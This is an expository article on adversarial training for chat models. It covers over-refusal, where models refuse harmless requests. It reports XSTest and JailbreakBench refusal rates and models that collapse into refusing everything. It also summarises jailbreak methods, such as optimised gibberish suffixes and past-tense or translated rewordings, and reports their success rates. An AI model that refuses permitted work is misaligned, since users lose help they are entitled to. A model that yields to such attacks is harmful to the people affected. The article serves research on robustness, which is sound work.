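# Adversarial training for language models as minimax optimisation: strengths, limits and over-refusal

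## What adversarial training and over-refusal are

Adversarial training makes a machine-learning model harder to fool. During training, an attacker, usually an algorithm, searches for the inputs that the model handles worst. The trainer adjusts the model to handle those inputs correctly, then the search repeats on the adjusted model. Researchers developed the method for image classifiers in the 2010s and later applied it to large language models, the systems behind chat assistants. There the usual aim is to stop people from extracting answers that the developer wants the model to withhold, such as help with a crime. The first attempts to do this had a side effect called over-refusal, in which the model also refuses harmless requests that it should answer.

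### Tokens, loss and refusal

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Studying", for example, can be one token or two ("study" and "ing"). The model represents each token as an embedding, which is a vector of numbers, and uses the sequence so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. Someone typing into a chat window can only replace one token with another, but a researcher with access to the model's internals can shift an embedding by any amount, even to a point that doesn't correspond to any word.

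Training makes small changes to a model's weights (its adjustable parameters) to lower a loss, a number that measures how far the model's output is from the desired output. The gradient of the loss gives the direction of each change. Developers first pre-train a model on a very large body of text, then fine-tune it by continuing the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Safety training is fine-tuning that teaches the model to recognise harmful requests and refuse them, often with an apology followed by a statement that it cannot help.

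### What counts as an adversarial input

*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives a typical definition of an adversarial example: an input that looks natural but was made by a small, well-crafted change to a real one, with the goal of making the model give the wrong output. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) altered the pixels of a panda photograph by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. A person still sees the same panda, but the network, which had classified the original correctly, labelled the altered version "gibbon" (reproduced in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, 2019).

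The textual counterpart starts with a harmful request that a chat model refuses. A program appends a string of tokens, typically gibberish to humans, and revises it until the model complies. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested such strings on two small open models in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*. Vicuna-7B complied with 5% of harmful requests without a string and 79% with one, while Guanaco-7B complied with 31% and 96%, respectively.

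The perturbation set, meaning all the changes an attacker is allowed to make to an input, differs between images and chat. For images, researchers usually cap the size of the change, because the altered image is supposed to look like the original. Jain and colleagues point out that this makes little sense for chat, where nobody checks the prompts by eye and an attack doesn't need to be invisible. They propose limiting the attacker's computing budget instead. Someone training a chat model to resist attacks therefore has no obvious perturbation set to use, and has to choose which attacks to train against.

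### The history before 2024

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial examples". They made barely visible changes to various pictures until a leading image classifier labelled them all "ostrich". Many such examples also fooled networks with a different design or different training data, so the weakness was not specific to one training run. Similarly, an attacker can craft a prompt on an open chat model and use it on a closed one. To try to fix the weakness, Szegedy and colleagues mixed a constantly refreshed pool of adversarial examples into the training data of a small network for reading handwritten digits. Its ordinary test error fell below 1.2%, against about 1.3% for the best standard technique they compared.

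Their search was slow, but Goodfellow and colleagues made the training practical. They argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. Suppose a unit sums $n$ inputs, each multiplied by a weight of average size $m$. If an attacker shifts every input by a tiny amount $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum moves by $\epsilon m n$, which can be large when there are thousands of pixels. If so, one gradient computation is enough to build an attack. Goodfellow and colleagues then trained on a loss that weighted ordinary and adversarial examples equally, generating new attacks against the current weights as training went on. On handwritten digits, the error rate on adversarial examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

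Goodfellow and colleagues also ran a control in which they trained on random noise of the same size, and this left the error on adversarial examples at 86% to 90%. The benefit came from searching for the worst case, while variety in the data did almost nothing. They described the procedure as minimising the worst-case error in a game against an adversary. Later work writes this as a minimax objective, in which the attacker first maximises the loss over the inputs and the trainer then minimises it over the weights.

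Adversarial training made image classifiers less accurate on unaltered pictures. *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) cites drops of as much as 10% on one standard dataset and 15% on another. Earlier work had found that the method made text classifiers more accurate, and *FreeLB* set out to exploit this, with the stated aim of improving accuracy, not security. It perturbed the embeddings of the input because nobody knew a reliable way to swap words without changing the meaning. BERT-base, a language model of the time that researchers fine-tuned for tasks such as classifying sentences, rose from 78.3 to 79.4 on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. *SMART* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2019) added a penalty on any change in the model's output under a small shift of the embeddings. This raised BERT-base from 63.5% to 71.2% on a small dataset about whether one sentence follows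 from another, but only from 84.5% to 85.6% on a much larger one.

These gains are real, but they are weak evidence about chat models. In sentence classification, each input has one correct label, which a small change to the input doesn't alter. A chat model has to refuse some requests and answer others that may look much the same, and the attacker can rewrite the prompt freely.

Jain and colleagues made one of the first attempts on models of this kind. Proper adversarial training was impractical because finding a single attack string could take hours on several processors, whereas an image attack may need one gradient step. Instead, they mixed hand-written harmful prompts, each paired with a refusal, into the fine-tuning data of a 7-billion-parameter model at a rate of 20%. This barely changed the automated attack's success rate, which was 96% without the harmful prompts and 95% to 96% with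 them. The result is weak evidence against adversarial training itself, because the training did not include attacks optimised against the model's current weights. It does suggest that refusal examples alone give no protection against an optimised attack.

When the fine-tuning data contained only harmful prompts, the model soon gave the refusal message to every prompt, including harmless ones. When training also pushed the model away from the harmful answers, it repeated "cannot" or "harm" in reply to most instructions, and lowering the share of harmful prompts to 5% did not fix this. Jain and colleagues point out that an image classifier can train on an attacked version of any picture, but it is unclear how to attack a harmless request, which should get an answer with or without the attack. The harmless data in their mix was an early form of the retain term, the part of the training loss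 that keeps behaviour on harmless prompts close to the original. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, report that the first method to succeed on chat models still needed such a term to keep the model from refusing all prompts.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness as two aims

Over-refusal is older than adversarial training of chat models. Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic described it in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They treated helpfulness and harmlessness as separate aims with separate data. For helpfulness, paid workers asked the model for help and chose the better of two answers. For harmlessness, workers tried to provoke the model and chose the more harmful answer. Bai and colleagues then trained preference models to predict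 these choices and used the models' scores as the reward in training the assistant.

Preference models trained only on helpfulness data or only on harmlessness data did far worse than chance on the other kind. A model trained only on helpfulness tends to give harmful answers to harmful requests the higher score, and one trained only on harmlessness tends to give useful replies a lower score. Training on both kinds of data largely solved this, and larger models handled the mix better. When harmlessness had ten times the weight in the loss, accuracy on helpfulness dropped by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion.

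At an early stage, many of the assistants gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, for example recommending therapy to a user who voiced any displeasure. Bai and colleagues attributed this to over-optimising harmlessness while under-optimising helpfulness. A flat "I can't answer that" probably earns a very good score on a hostile prompt, and a model can learn to give it just by learning to spot hostile prompts, which is easier than learning to be useful. Their data made the problem worse. Workers had picked the more harmful answer, so the model had no examples of thoughtful responses to bad requests. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed the problem. At least some of the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness therefore came from how they had collected and weighted the data, and is not necessarily a fixed trade-off.

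### Measuring robustness

Since a model that refuses everything is perfectly safe and useless, any assessment needs two measurements. The first is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, define it for a behaviour $y$ and $N$ attack prompts $x_1, \dots, x_N$ as

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c(f_T(x_i), y),$$

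where $f_T(x_i)$ is the model's answer, cut off after $T$ tokens, and $c$ is a classifier that returns 1 if the answer exhibits the behaviour and 0 if it does not. Their test set, HarmBench, lists 510 behaviours that break laws or widely held norms, 400 of them in text and 110 involving an image. It reserves 410 for testing, and developers may not tune their attacks or defences on those.

Mazeika and colleagues found that changing the cut-off $T$ could move the success rates of earlier studies by up to 30%, which made comparisons between papers close to meaningless. They fixed $T$ at 512.

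The choice of classifier matters at least as much. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) compared six automatic judges with the majority verdict of three human experts on 300 prompts and answers. Matching stock phrases agreed with the experts 56% of the time, HarmBench's classifier 78%, and the best judge, a general-purpose model with a suitable prompt, 91%. The paper's test set is smaller, with 100 harmful behaviours, but it pairs each with a harmless request on the same topic. For example, it pairs a request for a business plan for a fake charity with a request to describe businesses that have misused donations.

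The pairing showed that Llama 2, a chat model from Meta, could refuse many harmless requests and still be vulnerable to attack. It refused more than 60% of the harmless requests. Two well-known attacks succeeded on only 0% and 3% of the harmful ones, but another succeeded on 90%. An attack success rate is a lower bound on a model's vulnerability because it covers only the attacks that someone has tried. Some researchers therefore report a best-of-all attack success rate, which counts a request as broken if any attack in the set breaks it, or use an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence it is meant to defeat.

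### Measuring over-refusal with XSTest

The second measurement is the benign compliance rate, the share of harmless test requests that the model answers. The test set that researchers cite most often in this connection is XSTest, which Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, wrote by hand. It has 250 safe prompts, each a single English question that is clearly harmless but shares vocabulary with harmful ones. There are ten types, with 25 prompts each:

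- words with a second, innocent meaning, and figures of speech such as killing time;
- violent words with a harmless target (weeds) or in a harmless setting (a video game);
- definitions of unsafe words, and historical events;
- private details of public entities, and of fictional characters;
- real discrimination against nonsensical groups, and nonsensical discrimination against real ones.

Another 200 prompts are unsafe versions of the safe ones, changed as little as possible. For example, "kill a Python process", which means stopping a computer program, becomes "kill a person". These prompts show whether a model does well on the safe prompts simply because it answers everything.

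Röttger and colleagues sorted the answers by hand into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal, the last for replies that both decline and help. Any direct attempt at an answer counted as compliance, right or wrong. Their results date from late 2023 and are of historical interest, but they show the range. (A system prompt is a standing instruction that the developer places before the conversation.)

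| Model | Safe prompts: full + partial refusal | Unsafe prompts: full + partial refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original system prompt | 38% + 21.6% | 99.5% + 0.5% |
| Llama 2, no system prompt | 14% + 15.6% | 97.5% + 2.5% |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8% + 0.8% | 23.5% + 12.5% |
| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 9.6% + 9.2% | 87.5% + 9% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% + 2% | 97.5% + 2% |

GPT-4 refused nearly as many unsafe prompts as Llama 2 did but far fewer safe ones, so a model can refuse most of the same unsafe prompts without refusing as many safe ones. The measured rates also depend on the scoring rule. Llama 2 with its original system prompt has a benign compliance rate of 40% if partial refusals count as failures and 62% if they count as answers. Automatic scoring adds errors too. Phrase matching classified GPT-4's condolences on a dead hamster as a refusal because they began with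 "I'm sorry". Both automatic methods that Röttger and colleagues tried kept the broad ranking of the models but changed the percentages.

Röttger and colleagues suspect that the models had learned to react to single words, because words like "killing" rarely appeared in innocent contexts in the safety data. They could not check this, as the developers had not published the data. They also caution that XSTest can reveal specific faults, but that a model that passes may still wrongly refuse longer or less stylised requests.

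### Kinds of evidence

Four kinds of evidence bear on how adversarial training affects these two numbers. Theory can prove that a trade-off must exist, or need not, under stated assumptions, but the assumptions usually describe something much simpler than a chat model. Controlled experiments start from one model and change only the training, so they are the best guide to cause and effect. However, they mostly use small open models and a handful of attacks. Audits run the same tests on many finished models and can show whether robust models refuse more in general. They cannot easily show why, because the models differ in much besides their safety training. Observation of deployed systems covers the products people use, but a safety classifier, a separate model that screens prompts or answers, may be doing part of the refusing, and outsiders often cannot tell which component refused.

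## The minimax objective and how it is solved

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training the mathematical form that most later work uses, including the work on chat models. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small. Mądry and colleagues let an attacker change each input before they measure the loss:

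$$\min_{\theta}\ \rho(\theta), \qquad \rho(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big].$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- $\theta$ is the model's weights;
- $x$ is an input, such as the pixel values of an image, and $y$ is its correct label;
- $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution that the pairs $(x,y)$ come from, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it;
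- $\delta$ is the attacker's change to the input, and $S$ is the perturbation set;
- $L$ is the loss, and $\rho(\theta)$ is the average loss after the attacker has done its worst.

The inner maximisation attacks a given model, and the outer minimisation trains a model to withstand the attack. The attacker moves second, so it knows the weights and chooses a separate $\delta$ for every input. Statisticians have studied problems of this form since Abraham Wald's work in the 1930s and 1940s.

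### A linear example

A model with two weights is small enough to solve by hand. Its score is $s = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and it predicts the label $+1$ if the score is positive and $-1$ if it is negative. With weights $(1, -2)$, the input $(1, 0.2)$ has a score of $1 - 0.4 = 0.6$. The correct label is $y = +1$, so the prediction is correct. The logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-ys})$, is 0.44.

Now suppose the attacker can change each coordinate by at most 0.1. To lower the score, it reduces the first coordinate, which has a positive weight, and raises the second, which has a negative one. The worst input is therefore $(0.9, 0.3)$, and the score drops to 0.3. For a cap of $\epsilon$ per coordinate, the largest drop is $\epsilon(|w_1|+|w_2|)$, which is $3\epsilon$ here. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) derive the same rule for any number of coordinates in *Lecture 11*, the notes of an MIT course.

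| Largest change per coordinate | Worst input | Score | Logistic loss | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0.2) | 0.6 | 0.44 | correct |
| 0.1 | (0.9, 0.3) | 0.3 | 0.55 | correct |
| 0.3 | (0.7, 0.5) | −0.3 | 0.85 | wrong |

Random changes do much less damage than the worst-case change. If each coordinate moved up or down by 0.1 at random, the four possible scores would be 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, which still average 0.6. One of these four changes is the worst case, but with a thousand coordinates the share falls to one in $2^{1000}$. This helps explain why Goodfellow and colleagues got almost no protection from training on random noise.

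### One training step

A neural network has no such formula for its worst input, so the trainer has to search for it. Cevher (2023), in *Lecture 11*, the slides of a course at the Swiss university EPFL, sets out the procedure roughly like this:

1. Draw a small batch of training examples.
2. For each one, search for the change $\delta^*$ in the perturbation set that gives the highest loss under the current weights.
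3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the changed inputs $x+\delta^*$, and average it over the batch.
4. Move the weights a small step against that gradient, and start again with a new batch.

The usual method for the search is projected gradient ascent. (Most papers call it projected gradient descent, or PGD, although it climbs.) It repeats the update

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big).$$

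The attacker computes the gradient $\nabla_x L$ with respect to the input, with the weights fixed. The gradient's sign at each coordinate shows whether increasing or decreasing that coordinate raises the loss, and the attacker moves every coordinate by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises it. The projection $\Pi_{x+S}$ then returns the result to the nearest allowed point. If the constraint caps the change to each coordinate, the projection cuts off any excess over the cap.

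In the linear example, with a cap of 0.1 and $\alpha = 0.04$, the input moves from $(1, 0.2)$ to $(0.96, 0.24)$ and then to $(0.92, 0.28)$. A third step would reach $(0.88, 0.32)$, which is outside the set, so the projection returns it to $(0.9, 0.3)$. A weight update at $(0.9, 0.3)$ with a step size of 1 changes the weights to about $(1.38, -1.87)$, and the worst-case loss falls from 0.55 to 0.41. A single large step would also have found the worst input, because a linear model's gradient has the same sign pattern everywhere. In a deep network the gradient changes as the input moves, so the attacker has to recompute it at each step.

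Running an attack at every update takes a lot of computation, because each attack step needs its own gradient. Mądry and colleagues used 40 attack steps per update on handwritten digits and 7 on small colour photographs. Their digit network classified 89.3% of images correctly under the strongest attack they tried, while an ordinary network fell to 6.4% under a one-step attack. On the photographs, adversarial training raised accuracy under a 20-step attack from 3.5% to 45.8%.

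Network size also mattered. Ordinary training made very small networks accurate, but when Mądry and colleagues trained them against the strong attack, the networks ended up predicting the same class for every image, much like a chat model that refuses every request.

### Why the gradient at the worst input is enough

The weight update in step 4 needs justification because the quantity to minimise contains a maximum. When the weights change, the attacker's best choice changes too, so the gradient might seem to need an extra term to account for this change.

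Danskin's theorem, a result from the 1960s, shows that it does not. Write $\phi(\theta) = \max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$ for the worst-case loss on one example. Suppose that $S$ is closed and bounded, that the loss and its gradient with respect to $\theta$ are continuous, and that exactly one change $\delta^*$ attains the maximum. Then

$$\nabla\phi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta,\, x+\delta^*,\, y).$$

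Since $\delta^*$ is already the attacker's best choice, adjusting it after a tiny change in the weights would barely increase the loss. The trainer can therefore treat the attacked inputs as fixed data when computing the gradient, as in an ordinary training step.

Real networks don't meet all of these conditions. Many have kinks where the gradient jumps, though Mądry and colleagues argue that training will practically never land exactly on one. Another problem is that several inputs can tie for worst. Mądry and colleagues stated, as a corollary of the theorem, that the gradient at any one of these inputs gives a direction in which the worst-case loss falls. *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and Dadi, 2023) showed with a counterexample that this is false.

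Cevher gives a simple example. Let the loss be $\theta\delta$, with a single weight $\theta$ and $\delta$ anywhere between $-1$ and $1$. The worst-case loss is then $|\theta|$. At $\theta = 0$, every $\delta$ gives a loss of zero, so they all tie for the worst case. If the attacker picks $\delta = 1$, the gradient is 1 and the trainer lowers $\theta$, which raises $|\theta|$ however small the step. The original proof went from the fact that the worst-case loss rises along the gradient to the conclusion that it must fall in the opposite direction, but when several $\delta$ tie, it can rise in both directions.

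*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) points out that the same flaw applies to text models, where a step that makes the model less sensitive to one adversarial example may make it more sensitive to others. Latorre and colleagues propose computing the step's direction from several worst-case inputs at once. On some image networks, this made robustness rise faster early in training. However, the standard method did better on networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, two very common components, and they say current theory can't explain why. Cevher remarks that the missing guarantee does not seem to matter in practice. For now, the flaw looks more like a gap in the proof than a reason to avoid the standard method.

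There is also no general guarantee that the procedure converges. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues) proves that it may never converge, even for a linear classifier, if the attacker and the trainer take turns playing their best response. This can happen even though the game has a unique equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing only its own choice, and the classifier at that equilibrium is robust. Actual training takes small steps instead of playing best responses, so the result is a reason for caution but doesn't show that actual training will fail to converge.

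### When the attack misses the worst input

A weak attack is a much bigger problem than ties. The loss at any change the attacker finds is at most the true maximum, so the training loss is a lower bound on the worst-case loss. A low training loss can mean that the model is robust or that the attacker searched badly, and the loss alone isn't enough to tell which.

Mądry and colleagues trained an image classifier against a one-step attack, with the same limit on changes to the image as in their other runs. It classified 95.1% of images correctly under that attack and 0.0% under projected gradient ascent, a multi-step attack. The one-step attack produces a narrow range of inputs, and the network had learned to handle only those. A network of the same design trained against the multi-step attack classified 56.1% correctly under the one-step attack and 45.8% under the 20-step attack.

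Nobody can compute the true maximum of the loss for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues checked how close projected gradient ascent comes to it by restarting the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The searches ended at many different places, but the losses there were very similar, with no extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that a network robust to projected gradient ascent is robust to any attack that uses only gradients. They accept that isolated inputs with much higher loss could exist. The evidence is fairly strong for small changes to images, but little can be inferred from it about attacks on chat models in which a person rewrites the request, because such an attacker doesn't follow a gradient.

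Training can make some progress even when the search misses the worst input. If the input the attacker finds fools the model, updating the weights on that input lowers the loss there. Mądry and colleagues formalise this by applying Danskin's theorem to a smaller set in which that input is the worst one. The trained model is then protected against the perturbations that the attack can reach, which may not be all of them.

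Even a perfect search for the highest loss can miss an error. The trainer cares whether the prediction is wrong, but that is a yes-or-no quantity without a useful gradient, so the attacker maximises a smooth substitute. Cevher gives an example with four classes, of which "dog" is correct. Suppose one change makes the model give dog a probability of 0.49 and cat 0.51, and another makes it give dog 0.26 and every other class 0.25 or less. The usual loss, $-\log p(\text{dog})$, is 0.71 in the first case and 1.35 in the second. An attacker that maximises the loss will pick the second change, although only the first makes the model wrong. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that the attacker and the trainer should have different objectives.

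### What changes for language models

The perturbation set for text is discrete. If the attacker may append $m$ tokens from a vocabulary of size $|\mathcal{V}|$, there are $|\mathcal{V}|^m$ possible strings. With 32,000 tokens and a string of 20, that is about $10^{90}$, too many to check. The attacker also can't follow the gradient directly, because no intermediate points exist between two tokens. It can use the gradient to find promising swaps, then test them one by one. According to Xhonneux and colleagues, a single attack of this kind takes hundreds of thousands of model evaluations. Mazeika and colleagues made such attacks practical in training by keeping a pool of attack strings and improving them as the model changed, instead of starting from scratch each time.

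The alternative is to attack the embeddings. Xhonneux and colleagues let the attacker add a vector $\delta_i$ to the embedding of each token in the prompt, with a cap on its length:

$$S = \{\delta : \|\delta_i\|_2 \le \epsilon \ \text{ for every token } i\}.$$

Projected gradient ascent works here much as it does on images. They used 10 steps and set $\epsilon$ to between 0.05 and 0.1, relative to the average size of a token's embedding. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) drops this cap and limits only the number of steps. Its perturbation set is in effect a computing budget, as Jain and colleagues had suggested for chat.

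It isn't obvious that this should protect against real prompts. A user can't type a shifted embedding, and appending a string makes the prompt longer, which no shift of the existing embeddings does. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offer the first theoretical explanation. They study a simplified transformer (the type of network behind most language models) with linear attention. Its prompt contains $N$ numerical examples of a linear relationship, and its task is to apply the relationship to a new input. During training, the attacker shifts the embeddings by up to $\epsilon$. In the test, it shifts the last $M$ examples themselves by up to $\rho$. Fu and Wang prove that the worst-case error is at most

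$$\mathcal{O}\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4}\right)+\mathcal{O}(1),$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest. If these stay the same, a larger $\epsilon$ in training gives a lower bound on the error in the test. This is a reason to expect some transfer from embeddings to inputs, but not a strong one. The result is an upper limit with a constant part that $\epsilon$ doesn't reduce, it holds for training on a simplified loss, and the attacks in it are small numerical shifts and not changes of wording.

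Hu and colleagues explain that the goal of the training also differs for a chat model, which must produce a safe output for any prompt rather than keep a label unchanged.

Finally, the attack is targeted. Each training example has a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $y_{\text{harm}}$ and a safe answer $y_{\text{safe}}$. In the experiments of Xhonneux and colleagues, the safe answer was always the same short apology and refusal. The attacker looks for the change that makes the harmful answer most likely:

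$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\delta\in S}\ \log p_\theta(y_{\text{harm}} \mid x+\delta).$$

Here $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives the answer $y$ to the prompt $x$. The trainer then adjusts the weights to make the safe answer more likely and the harmful one less likely on the attacked prompt:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\underbrace{-\log p_\theta(y_{\text{safe}} \mid x+\delta^*)}_{\text{toward refusal}}\ +\ \underbrace{\log p_\theta(y_{\text{harm}} \mid x+\delta^*)}_{\text{away from harm}}\Big].$$

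Mazeika and colleagues introduced this pair of losses, with $-\log(1-p_\theta(y_{\text{harm}} \mid x+\delta^*))$ as the away part. The two versions differ once the harmful answer is already unlikely. When its probability drops from 1% to 0.01%, the version with $\log p$ falls by 4.6, while the original falls by only 0.01. The $\log p$ version has no lower bound, so training keeps pushing the probability down. Xhonneux and colleagues added cut-offs so that training would not over-optimise either part. They also tried the original version with their embedding attacks, but could not find a model that was robust and still useful. Hu and colleagues, however, found that removing the cut-offs improved robustness. The details of the loss clearly matter, but nobody seems to have a theory of which form is best.

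Neither part involves a harmless prompt, so most methods add a retain term.

The procedure of Xhonneux and colleagues is not strictly a minimax problem, because the attacker maximises only the away part while the trainer minimises the sum of both parts. Danskin's theorem justifies ignoring the dependence of $\delta^*$ on the weights for the away part, but not for the toward part, where $\delta^*$ need not be the worst change. Xhonneux and colleagues mention a separate attack that makes the safe answer less likely, but leave it for future work and note that running two attacks would take more computation. Hu and colleagues write the objective so that the attacker also maximises the sum, which restores the minimax form.

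Both versions are also limited because the away part of the loss covers only one harmful answer per request. A model could make that text very unlikely and still give the same help in other words, and the loss would not directly reflect this.

### Two sources of error

Mądry and colleagues defined $\rho(\theta)$ as an average over all the inputs that the model might meet. In practice the trainer has only a finite set of $n$ examples. Hu and colleagues therefore distinguish the population robust risk from the empirical robust risk:

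$$R_{\text{pop}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big], \qquad R_{\text{emp}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x_i+\delta, y_i),$$

where $q$ is the true distribution of prompts and answers. (For a chat model, $L$ is the sum of the toward and away parts.) Training can go wrong at either stage. The attacker may fail to find the maximum for a training prompt, which is an optimisation error. Or the training prompts may be too few or too similar to represent $q$, so that the empirical risk is low and the population risk is high.

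Better attacks reduce only the first error. Hu and colleagues argue that work on chat models has concentrated on this error and neglected the second. As evidence, they cite models that refuse a heavily optimised attack but comply when someone puts the same request in the past tense or translates it into another language. The reworded requests are ordinary sentences that the training data did not cover.

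I think the diagnosis is right as far as it goes, but the line between the two errors depends on the choice of $S$.

If the perturbation set contained every translation and rewording of a prompt, the same failures would count as optimisation errors, because the attacker would have missed a worse input in the set. No one can search such a set thoroughly, so adding varied prompts to the data is the more practical remedy.

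In *Why Adversarial Training Can Hurt Robust Accuracy*, Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2023) studied classifiers attacked with changes that a person can notice. They found that adversarial training helped when there was enough data, but could lower accuracy on new attacked inputs when the training sample was small.

Averaging can hide failures too. A model may have a low mean loss and still do very badly on a few prompts. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, add a second worst case to deal with this. After the attacker has chosen its perturbations, a further maximisation shifts weight towards the training examples with the highest losses $L_i$, within a limit on how far the weights may move from equal. Apart from a term that doesn't involve the losses, the average becomes

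$$\tau\log\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{L_i/\tau}\Big).$$

If two prompts have losses of 0 and 2, their mean is 1, but with $\tau = 1$ the formula gives 1.43, and the harder prompt gets 88% of the weight in the gradient. A very large $\tau$ brings back the plain average, and a very small one leaves only the worst prompt. In the experiments, this reweighting usually lowered attack success rates, though in one run on Llama 3 the rate reached 0% while the score on harmless queries fell to 65%. The method only reweights prompts that are in the data, so it can't help with those that are missing.

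### What a low training loss guarantees

A low enough worst-case loss guarantees that a classifier stays correct under every allowed change, including changes that nobody has tried. In the linear example, the prediction is correct whenever the logistic loss is below $\log 2$, or about 0.69. With a cap of 0.1 the worst-case loss is 0.55, so no allowed change can flip the label, but the same model fails at a cap of 0.3. Similarly, Mądry and colleagues trained a network for digits with a cap of 0.3 on each pixel, and its accuracy dropped sharply soon after the attacker exceeded that cap. The network kept considerable resistance to changes measured in a different way, so protection can extend beyond the perturbation set, but the objective does not guarantee it. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) describes adversarial training as giving good robustness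 at least against the kind of perturbation used in training.

The guarantee also requires the true maximum, which can be computed for a linear model but not for a chat model. For a chat model, a low training loss means only that the listed harmful answers are unlikely, on average, for the training prompts and under the changes the attack found. The model may still give harmful answers under other kinds of attack or to other prompts, and without a retain term the loss does not measure how the model treats harmless requests.

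## What theory says about the cost of robustness

Used alone, the toward and away parts of the loss that Xhonneux and colleagues use have an unwanted solution, which is a model that replies to every prompt with the same refusal. The two parts reward a model for giving the safe answer to attacked harmful prompts and for not giving the harmful one, and this model does both. With Mazeika and colleagues' version of the away part, both parts are zero for this model, the lowest possible value. No attack can raise them, because the model's output doesn't depend on its input.

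The toward and away parts of the loss include no harmless prompts, so a model that refuses everything has the same loss on them as one that refuses only the harmful prompts under attack. Training on these parts alone resembles training a classifier on examples of a single class, because a model that always refuses gets every example right. An image classifier that always predicts "cat" gets most of its training images wrong, since they include other classes.

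Refusing everything is probably an easier solution for training to reach than refusing selectively, because the model only has to make one reply very likely rather than recognise harmful requests under attack. When Jain and colleagues trained a model on harmful prompts alone, it soon refused everything. Training doesn't have to end there, though, as many other sets of weights do equally well.

### The retain term

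The usual repair is to add harmless prompts to the loss, in one of two forms. The cross-entropy form uses a set $\mathcal{D}_u$ of harmless prompts $x$ with good answers $y$, and trains the model to make those answers likely:

$$L_{\text{CE}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_u}\big[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

The other form uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It compares the model with $p_{\theta_0}$, the model before adversarial training:

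$$L_{\text{KL}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_u}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big], \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

Suppose the original model answers a harmless prompt 98% of the time and refuses it 2% of the time, with no other outcomes. The KL term is 0 if adversarial training leaves these rates unchanged, 0.60 if the refusal rate rises to 50%, and 6.67 if it rises to 99.9%. The term grows without limit as the refusal rate approaches 100%, so refusing everything is no longer a perfect solution.

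A weight sets the balance between the two aims. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, write the whole problem as

$$\min_\theta\ \alpha\,L_{\text{adv}}(\theta) + (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{CE}}(\theta),$$

where $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the loss on attacked harmful prompts and $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\alpha = 1$ the refuse-everything solution returns, and at $\alpha = 0$ there is no adversarial training.

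The cross-entropy form needs written answers and pulls the model towards their content and style. The KL form needs only prompts, but it copies the original model's faults along with its strengths. If the original refused a harmless prompt 60% of the time, the KL term penalises lowering that rate as well as raising it. Hu and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with KL because earlier work had found that KL kept models more useful.

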